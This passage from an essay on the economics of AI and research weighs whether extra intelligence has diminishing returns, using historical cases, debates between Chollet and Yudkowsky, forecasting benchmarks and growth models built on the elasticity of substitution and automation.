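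In about a third of Merton's multiples, the discoveries were also ten or more years apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists ignored them until others rediscovered them in 1900. Mendel's place on the list counts as evidence that he was replaceable, but replacing him took 34 years. A more able researcher matters most for problems like his, which few people are working on or most are approaching in the wrong way.

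### Why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical case for comparing these explanations, because the pace of invention rose sharply within a few generations and human brains could not have changed that fast.

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain because wages there were unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, which made machines that saved labour and burned coal worth inventing there and not elsewhere. His clearest example is the spinning jenny, a simple machine that let one worker spin many threads at once. Allen calculates that buying one earned a return of about 38 per cent a year in Britain, 2.5 per cent in France and less than zero in India. Around 1790 Britain had about 20,000 jennies and France about 900.

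Ability plays only a small part in this account. Allen thinks people in many countries could have designed a jenny, but developing it took years of costly trial and error, and only British wages were high enough to make that worthwhile. More inventors would have done little for mechanical spinning in India. But critics have disputed his wage figures. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found in 2019 that British women who spun by hand earned very little, which would have made the jenny less profitable than Allen calculates.

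Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, puts more weight on knowledge. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), he argues that people in eighteenth-century Europe came to believe that understanding nature could improve production, and created scientific societies, journals and encyclopaedias to spread that understanding. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 used the pressure of the atmosphere, which scientists had discovered only in the previous century. France had excellent scientists too, but Britain had more skilled craftsmen who could turn designs into working machines. James Watt had the idea for a much better steam engine in 1765, but he couldn't get an accurate enough cylinder until John Wilkinson adapted a new method for boring cannon about ten years later.

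Mokyr gives able people a larger role than Allen does, but he means a small, well-trained minority. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested this idea in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015). They measured the size of local educated elites by subscriptions to a late-1770s edition of the *Encyclopédie*, the great reference work of the French Enlightenment. The edition had about 8,000 subscribers, most of them in France, where they made up roughly one person in 4,000.

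Among nearly 200 French cities, those with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850. These cities had not grown unusually fast before 1750, so the subscribers were not simply a sign of places already booming. Literacy was higher in richer places but didn't predict growth. Firms in areas with many subscribers were also more productive, especially in industries where technology was advancing quickly.

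This supports Mokyr's view that a tiny elite can matter more for new technology than average education. It is less clear what the subscribers contributed. The historian Robert Darnton found that they were mostly nobles, clergy, lawyers and officials, with few manufacturers, so they may have been a sign that a town was open and curious rather than the people who modernised its industry. Subscribing also took money and an interest in ideas, so it isn't a direct measure of reasoning ability.

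Allen's and Mokyr's explanations are partly compatible, since high wages can make an invention profitable while shared knowledge makes it possible. Neither explanation depends on Britons having become cleverer. Both imply that the return to extra ability depends on an inventor's surroundings, and that it was probably much higher in Watt's Britain, with its craftsmen and coal mines, than in a society without them.

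### When the minds are machines

The collective view can support the case for very fast progress from AI, although people often use it to argue the opposite. Companies can copy AI systems exactly and in large numbers, and the systems can exchange what they learn almost instantly. Human learners lose something in every generation, and c represents this loss in Henrich's equation. For a skill with a c/v ratio of 7, eliminating that loss would help as much as multiplying the number of learners by about 1,100. A machine that can compare thousands of designs at once should also be less prone to the overload that Fay and colleagues suspected in their students.

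A lack of variety is a more serious problem. In Henrich's model, progress comes from learners whose results differ from what they copied. If both v and c fell to zero, skill would never decline, but it would never improve either. A million copies of one system, with the same training, may keep trying the same ideas. Developers could reduce this problem by varying what each copy reads, tries and works on, but the number of copies alone would still overstate how much they add to the collective brain.

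AI could also reduce the variety of ideas that reach people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models research in two stages. AI first condenses existing knowledge, and people then combine what is left into new ideas. People need enough material to combine, but too much overwhelms them. Condensing relieves the overload but discards some knowledge that would have proved useful later. For example, engineers first cut grooves into runways for the space shuttle, and others later used the technique to make roads safer. An AI tool that searched only for knowledge about roads might have left it out.

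Mi and colleagues call the result an "AI trap". When people receive a moderate amount of condensed knowledge, faster AI progress lowers each researcher's productivity, because the loss of useful ideas outweighs the relief from overload. When the amount is low or high, faster AI progress raises productivity.

Even with the trap, faster AI progress always raises long-run growth in the model, and the economy makes up for less productive researchers by employing more of them. That result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Along the model's steady path, the stock of knowledge grows exactly as fast as AI improves, so doubling the rate of AI progress doubles economic growth. The model also assumes that only human brains can create new ideas, which already looks too strict because AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The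 warning about filtering is more durable, since it applies whenever a machine chooses what a researcher, human or artificial, gets to see.

Some knowledge never reaches the filter because nobody has written it down, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a millimetre tall. Making them takes countless small techniques spread among many employees, some of whom may not notice everything they do. A rival has no written account of these techniques to steal, and hiring a few of the employees would bring only part of the knowledge.

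A very intelligent machine that had read everything ever published would therefore still lack the knowledge to make the mirrors. It might learn how if the company fitted its workers and equipment with cameras and sensors, and it could then suggest and test small changes to the process. But the company would have to give it access to the factory, and every test would use real glass and take as long as the polishing itself.

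Once a machine had learned the skill, its know-how would also be largely tacit, because nobody can read a technique off the billions of numbers inside a neural network. But the company could copy those numbers in minutes, which it can't do with a master craftsman's skill, so every new factory with suitable equipment could start with the full skill of the first.

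## Whether extra intelligence has diminishing returns

Studies of inventors and scientists compare people with one another, so they can't show how much a mind far above the human range would add to research with the same laboratories, data and colleagues as human researchers. Arguments about such a mind rely instead on theory and on the few fields where machines already outperform every human.

### Depth, speed, copies and memory

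"More intelligence" can mean several things, and they help with different problems. Suppose a chemist is stuck. She could get help from a colleague who reasons better than she does, one who thinks no better but a hundred times as fast, a hundred colleagues of her own ability, or one who remembers every chemistry paper ever published. The hundred colleagues can check a hundred separate ideas at once, but they can't finish a chain of a hundred consecutive steps much sooner than one of them could. The faster colleague can speed up both kinds of work. Remembering every paper doesn't help if the missing fact isn't in any of them.

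A large group of people can fail to match one more capable person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He attributes the result partly to how slowly people exchange ideas by talking, a problem that copies of a machine might mostly avoid.

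He also guesses at two effects of speed that no one has measured. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but couldn't run any new physical experiments, he would expect their field to advance perhaps 50 times as fast, which is what would happen if about 2 per cent of the work could not be sped up. He thinks giving the same researchers computers that were 1,000 times as fast would speed up the field by a factor of five at most.

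### Chollet's rounder ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, argues that intelligence has an upper limit. In posts quoted on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. That efficiency has a maximum, and Chollet compares approaching it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball nears a perfect sphere. He thinks clever people are slightly below the limit and that the remaining gains are small.

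Yudkowsky's reply to an earlier essay by Chollet has a coin-tossing example that helps to test this. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and an observer has to discover this by watching. After M heads and N tails, a simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads as:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points after 12 tosses, 3 points after 200 and 1 point after 2,000. A genius could do little better with the same tosses, because they contain no more information.

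Now suppose that the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated for ever. Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, so someone who relies on it will always guess tails and be wrong a third of the time. Anyone who spots the pattern will always be right. Extra intelligence therefore greatly improves predictions of this sequence, although it is nearly worthless for predicting the first.

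Chollet's conclusion therefore depends on how many unsolved problems contain patterns that people can't see. The existence of a limit doesn't show how many there are. Yudkowsky calls it a mistake to reason "bounded, therefore harmless", since a supernova's heat is also finite.

Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but says that people can get most of these from tools. The blogger Alex Towell objects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help anyone think about more than a handful of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because a protein's shape depends on how all its parts affect one another. But AlphaFold also needed data from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

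Chollet could count AlphaFold as a human tool because people built it. His ceiling would then apply only to one narrow ability, and research could still speed up enormously as the tools improve.

### Irreducible error in forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the view of AI as a coming superintelligence, make a more testable argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that in many important tasks people already perform close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that comes from chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

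Chance limits how much better forecasting can improve a score. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 0.6 scores 0.22. An error of ten percentage points makes the score only about 5 per cent worse, and it takes a great many questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

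AI has quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their system equalled "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, on a test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several more systems. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with people's past performance.

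The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and machines the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

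Both sides expected machines to reach parity with humans, so that result doesn't decide between them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls forecasting a great test case. If the bots level off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if they keep improving, the human level probably has no special significance. Writing in July 2026, he expected a decisive answer within two years. However, levelling off would be weak evidence about mathematics, where chance doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

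A cheaper forecast can also be valuable even if it is no more accurate. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a betting site. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits.

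### Chaos and missing data

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times as precise would extend it by 20 days. Better reasoning adds nothing once the forecaster knows the right equations and has the computing power to solve them. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist known for the "butterfly effect", concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent" (quoted in Lawfare).

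This argument applies more to prediction than to control. A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute ahead but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes. Similarly, an error that doubles every day stays small if a machine corrects it every hour. In such cases, quick correction matters more than deep reasoning, and it may need very little intelligence.

Missing data are a more general obstacle, though intelligence can reduce the amount of data a problem needs. Suppose one of 27 coins is heavier than the rest, and someone has to find it using only a balance. Comparing the coins in pairs could take 13 weighings, but weighing nine against nine, then three against three, then one against one always takes three. No one, however intelligent, could guarantee finding the coin in two, because each weighing has three possible results, so two weighings can distinguish only nine cases. A brilliant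 scientist can similarly replace many experiments with a few well-chosen ones, but still needs to run some experiments.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the history of the human brain to assess the returns to intelligence. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same thinking with 19 per cent, and extra thinking had been of little use, natural selection would have favoured the lower energy use and the brain would have shrunk. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so more thinking must have been worth the increasing energy it required. Each further improvement also doesn't seem to have taken evolution ten times as long as the one before.

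This is a clever argument against steeply diminishing returns over the range from ape to human. But evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which are very different from research. Human brains have also stopped getting larger over evolutionary time. Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have levelled off recently, and that the fossil record provides hardly any quantitative evidence.

The largest objection is that humans may have made a one-time gain when language let them build up knowledge over generations. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only slightly past that threshold, since they can't copy whole skills from one head to another. Better communication also seems to have brought large gains long after people learned to speak and write, as with the printing press.

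His main question is whether a mind could keep improving itself. Suppose each improvement enables another that is k times as large. If k is a half, the improvements add up to only twice the first. If k is 1 or more, they add up without limit. He calls the case where k is low a "fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one copy would. He expects k to be well above 1, but the evolutionary evidence can't establish this because it doesn't measure how hard it is to improve a mind already above the human level.

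### Beyond the best people

Human ability is evidently not the upper limit in some fields. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from only the rules, and within three days it was better than an earlier version that had beaten one of the world's best players. AI has also settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Yudkowsky argues that no one could have inferred such results from the achievements of the most capable humans, whose brains are all about the same size and speed.

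But Go is unusually well suited to machine learning. In those three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. The program could generate its own experience because the rules of Go are exact and every game has a clear winner. A computer can't generate true facts about cells this way. Mathematics is more like Go than biology is, since a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory.

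Smith suggests that machines might also discover what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for anyone to understand or explain but reliable enough for a machine to use. Linguists never found simple laws that would let a computer converse, yet language models learned to do it. Smith wonders whether plasma, turbulence and economies might follow cloud laws too.

The idea is speculative, and a Noahpinion reader replied that engineers control many systems they don't fully understand by measuring deviations and correcting them with simple rules. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of plasma. If cloud laws exist, finding them will depend more on memory and plentiful data than on deep reasoning, so even Chollet's ceiling would not rule out their discovery.

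### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei accepts much of the case for limits and still expects very fast progress. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five factors that hold intelligence back and argues that it can find ways around some of them in time:

| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence might change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests in cell cultures could replace some tests on animals |
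| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few results to choose between theories | Better designs could speed up the building of a larger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | No one can untangle all the chemistry of the human body | New tools could isolate or alter one part at a time |
| Constraints from humans | Laws and habits delay useful technologies | Reformers could improve the system of clinical trials |
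| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, which means many teams could pursue them at once. He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments take a fixed time and have to follow others.

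Amodei's forecast depends on more than a tenfold rise in major discoveries. If major discoveries drive half of all progress in biology and the other half continues at its old pace, a tenfold rise speeds up the whole field only 5.5 times, which gives roughly 28 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei reaches his higher figure by assuming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries.

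His best-known evidence is also weaker than it looks. He writes that scientists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Scientists noticed the odd DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't know what they did. Three groups guessed their role in 2005 after noticing that the sequences matched the DNA of viruses, and an experiment confirmed it only in 2007. Gene editing followed in 2012, so the delay that ingenuity alone might have closed was closer to five years. A mind with a perfect memory might have shortened the earlier delay too, since it could have noticed the match with viral DNA sooner.

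Amodei's forecast also relies on the number and speed of AIs, since he imagines millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Biology might speed up a great deal even if the copies reasoned no better than today's best scientists.

### Genius on demand

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, ask what such an abundance of geniuses would do. In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer to only one of them, in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, so they become less reliable as the distance d grows, and they are useless beyond a distance q. Geniuses can work out any answer exactly, but the effort costs more the further they go:

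value from a routine worker = 1 − d/q, or zero beyond q

value from a genius = 1 − η · d²

A low η (eta) means that the genius finds distant questions easier. As an example, let q be 0.25, and let η be 1 for human geniuses and 3 for machines, which are good but less efficient:

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Machine genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
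| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before machine geniuses are available, human geniuses are scarce, and a sensible manager assigns them first to questions at a distance of 0.25, because routine workers can't help there and the cost of genius is still low. Once machine geniuses are plentiful, they can handle those questions almost as well, so the human geniuses move to the furthest questions, where their advantage is greatest. Routine workers keep their old questions for a while because organisations are slow to change, but in the long run machines replace them completely.

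Routine workers alone produce a total value of 0.25 across the whole line, where 1 would mean a perfect, costless answer to every question. Unlimited machine geniuses raise the total to 0.75. Machines as efficient as the best humans would raise it to 0.92, and an infinitely able mind would add only 0.08 more.

That ceiling exists because Agrawal and colleagues place the questions on a line of finite length. If the line went on forever, greater ability would always bring new questions within reach, but returns would still diminish because the total value would grow with the square root of efficiency. A machine four times as efficient would produce twice as much value.

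The model isn't enough to determine how fast science would advance, because its geniuses don't add their answers to what everyone knows. In real research, each answer becomes a new starting point that is closer to other answers. The model also has no laboratories, so finding an answer takes only thinking. In a later essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises, Agrawal and Gans write that an AI's solutions may look persuasive on paper but fail in use, so firms will have to test them.

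### When to add intelligence and when to add data

How much extra intelligence helps depends mainly on whether the necessary information already exists and how cheaply someone can check an answer:

| Kind of problem | Example | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are exact and checking is cheap | Go, mathematical proofs, some software | Deeper reasoning, speed and copies |
| The information exists but is scattered or tangled | Protein structures, links between distant fields | Memory and breadth |
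| The information doesn't exist yet | Physics beyond the reach of today's accelerators | New data, from well-chosen experiments |
| Tiny differences decide the outcome | Weather months ahead | Precise measurement, or fast correction |

A new instrument can move a problem from one row to another. Before DNA sequencing became cheap, many questions about inherited disease had to wait for data, however able the researchers were. Cheap sequencing then produced more data than researchers could interpret, and extra intelligence became much more useful. A single project can also involve several kinds of problem. Someone developing a drug has to find clues scattered across thousands of papers and design a molecule. Greater intelligence could speed up both tasks, but finding out whether the drug is safe over ten years of use would still require people to take it for that long.

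## Bottlenecks in research and production

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through it. The shuttle could fly safely only if every essential part worked, so better engines or faster computers would not have saved it. Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the O-ring.

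Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the output of the whole process. A long safety study, for example, is a weak link in drug development, however quickly a machine can design the drug. How much a weak link matters depends on whether plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. A baker can replace butter with oil but can't make up for a missing oven with extra flour.

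### How much unlimited thinking would add

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily people can make such swaps. In a standard formula, output depends on the amount x of each task and on a weight a for the task's importance:

output = (a₁ · x₁^ρ + a₂ · x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ (rho) is negative, so a task's term in the brackets shrinks as its amount grows. An unlimited amount reduces the term to zero, but the other tasks' terms remain and keep output finite. As σ approaches zero, the scarcest task alone determines output, as with left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another.

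The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) to work out what happens when some tasks become unlimited and the rest stay the same. In a competitive market, a task's share of total cost equals its term's share of the sum in the brackets. Suppose thinking makes up a share s of the cost of research. If thinking becomes unlimited, its terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives the increase in output:

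gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If thinking is half the cost, the gain is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The bottom row of this table gives the results, and the rows above it cover smaller increases in thinking:

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 1.82 | 2.69 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.26 | 1.98 | 5.33 | 10 |
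| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2 | 16 | No limit |

At a σ of 0.5, doubling the amount of thinking raises research output by a third, but increasing it from ten times the original amount to a hundred times adds only 9 per cent. The same figures apply to a project split equally between thinking and waiting for results, which even instant thinking would only shorten by half.

σ hardly matters for a small increase in thinking, since doubling the amount of thinking adds between 21 and 41 per cent in every column, but it matters more than anything else for a huge increase. Two people who put σ at 0.5 and 0.8 could agree about every effect of AI on research so far and still give estimates of the effect of unlimited machine intelligence that differ by a factor of eight.

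In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) answers Amodei's question about the "marginal returns to intelligence" using the same three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit total research output. A laboratory with very capable AI may therefore gain more from extending it to one more task than from making it better at the tasks it already does.

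### Why unlimited software might add only 2 per cent

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If every task that software now does became unlimited and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. They estimate that all the work people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. Making that work unlimited would raise GDP by half if σ is 0.5, and by slightly less than a fifth if it is 0.3.

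Many people who work on AI think these figures are far too small, and there are two good reasons to expect larger ones. Besides doing more of what software does today, very cheap software would take over work that people now do by hand or don't do at all, which would raise s itself.

The formula also assumes that people stay in their original tasks, but those whose work is automated could move to the remaining tasks. If they were equally good at those tasks, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). If machines took over half of all work and could do unlimited amounts of it, output would then quadruple instead of doubling at σ = 0.5, and would double even at σ = 0, because twice as many people would do the remaining work. Moving people doesn't help, however, when the scarce input is a particle accelerator or the time that cells take to grow.

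### What research needs besides thinking

Research requires experiments, instruments, computing power, human trials and waiting as well as thinking. How much of each it requires differs greatly between fields. A mathematician needs little besides time and a computer, whereas astronomers waited more than twenty years for the James Webb Space Telescope, which cost about 10 billion dollars.

Drug development is one of the few fields with detailed cost figures. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that companies spent about 1.4 billion dollars for each new drug that regulators approved, including money spent on failures but not the cost of tying up capital. Clinical trials made up nearly 70 per cent of this. Approval came about eight years after the first tests on people. If σ is 0.5, making everything before the trials unlimited and free would lead to about 45 per cent more drugs.

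But a machine that chose better drug candidates would save money on trials as well as laboratory work, because nearly nine in ten of the drugs that entered trials failed. If it doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. The share of spending that now goes to trials therefore doesn't show how much of that spending better thinking could avoid.

For research as a whole, time is easier to measure than cost. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (November 2026), by Benjamin Jones, Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, divides research in 34 fields into more than 7,000 tasks. Gathering data takes about 29 per cent of research time, analysing it 28 per cent and writing 16 per cent, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). In biology, chemistry and materials science, researchers spend about 40 per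 cent of their time on physical work.

Staff are also only part of a laboratory's cost. Suppose that pay makes up 60 per cent of the budget and that staff spend 40 per cent of their paid time on physical work. Thinking then accounts for 36 per cent of the total cost. With a σ of 0.5 and everything else fixed, unlimited thinking would raise the laboratory's output by 56 per cent.

### Estimates for different fields

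The Anthropic study goes on to estimate how much AI could raise research output if budgets stayed the same. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives these figures, as multiples of current output:

| Field | Wide use of current AI | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15 to 16 |
| Computing | 1.96 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3 to 4 |

The estimates for current AI are close to what researchers would gain from having more time. If AI took over half of a statistician's hours, she could finish twice as many projects. The larger estimates are also plausible, given the assumptions. If physical work is 40 per cent of the effort in chemistry, and people and money can move to it freely, a σ of 0.3 implies a 3.7-fold gain.

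None of these gains has happened yet. The estimates leave out part of the cost of equipment and materials, which matters most in laboratory sciences, and they don't account for the quality of the extra hypotheses. Language models also produced many of the ratings of what AI can do, and Anthropic sells the AI being rated. The contrast between fields is more reliable than the exact multiples because it depends mainly on how much of the work is physical.

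Because ideas get harder to find, even the highest estimated increase in research input would have a limited effect on technology if it happened only once. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, a lasting fifteenfold increase in every field would eventually make technology about 2.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

Scientists already report that other stages of research are holding them back. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produces. The backlog could be growing because AI speeds up the production of ideas more than their testing. But it could also be growing because the new ideas are worse, and the survey can't show how many are worth testing.

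### Evidence on the value of σ

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ, because firms can respond to expensive labour by giving whole tasks to machines. That makes it easier to substitute machines for labour than to substitute one task for another.

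The history of computers also suggests that σ is below 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income that went to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent in recent years.

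This evidence comes from the production of goods and services, and research may be different. A car factory needs a fixed list of parts, but a scientist who can't run one experiment may find another way to answer the question. No estimate of σ for research as a whole is as well established.

σ also tends to rise when people have time to adapt. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson studied how the American economy responded to expensive oil. From one year to the next, firms could hardly replace energy with labour or machines at all. But energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, so over decades there was considerable room to substitute. A σ measured over a year or two may therefore be much too low for a forecast that covers thirty years. Finding ways round a shortage takes research, though, and that research may have slow steps of its own.

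### Automating the work that produces ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) asks whether growth would explode if machines took over research. It starts from Baumol's cost disease, in which growth comes to depend on what is essential and hard to improve. When farming became far more productive, food became cheap and agriculture's share of GDP fell towards zero. Further advances in farming then added little to growth, while services that had barely improved took up a larger share of the economy.

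In their model, machines take over one task after another, and people concentrate on those that remain. If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, the share left to people halves about every 35 years but never reaches zero. In their example for the whole economy, machines end up doing nearly everything, but workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

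The same process in research could keep technology growing even if the population and the number of researchers stay the same. If machines are plentiful and people are the bottleneck, effective research input grows by 2/(1 − σ) per cent a year, or about 2.9 per cent if σ is 0.3. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology then grows by almost 1 per cent a year.

But this growth doesn't accelerate, because ideas become harder to find each year, which offsets the gains from automating more tasks. The economist Matt Clancy describes a simpler case in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks in innovation each year, which frees people to spend 1 per cent more time on each of the others. If each task also needs 1 per cent more time because innovation is getting harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant.

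Clancy thinks this may be what happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over a lot of work and growth stayed at about 2 per cent. For growth to explode in this kind of model, machines must either take over tasks much faster or take over all of them. Once no human task remains, more output can provide more machine researchers, who can raise output further, as in Davidson's loop.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

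Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each of several industries and to judge which ones machines did in each decade. It estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and have since taken over roughly 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

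They then divided productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

From 1950 to 2023, TFP in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year. General improvement, which includes people getting better at their tasks, contributed about −0.1 points. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Because capital received 35 per cent of income, this gap contributed nearly 1.3 points.

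A firm gains almost nothing on the day it replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. It gains later, as the machine keeps improving at a task where the worker would have stayed about the same. For example, graduates are probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than they were in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti then imagined that machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks after 1950. This would have removed 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023. Machines would have done the same tasks ever more cheaply, until those tasks were a negligible part of total costs and further improvement made no difference. The loss is smaller in other industries, partly because the calculation stops automation at a later date. Stopping it in 1987 would have removed 57 per cent of later TFP growth in car making and 20 per cent in computers.

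The 87 per cent figure is much less certain than it sounds. It falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1, and rises to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. It depends even more on ChatGPT's judgements. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They also assume that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could have used them for anything new, although companies would surely have spent less on improving them.

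The result supports both optimists and sceptics about AI. It suggests that making computers better at what they already do will add little to growth, and that moving work from people to machines has been the main source of growth. If AI can take over a large share of the remaining work within a few years, growth could rise sharply.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks produce further ideas. They ran it under two assumptions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, in which TFP grew by 12.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017.

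| Assumption | Result in the version of March 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI continues the general pattern | Growth rises to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 |
| The whole economy becomes like the computer industry | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both cases because automation and ideas speed each other up, but it explodes only when machines take over the last human tasks. As in Roodman's projection, the date of the explosion is informative, although the infinite income is not a literal forecast. Even if the whole economy advanced like the computer industry, the explosion would be more than thirty years away.

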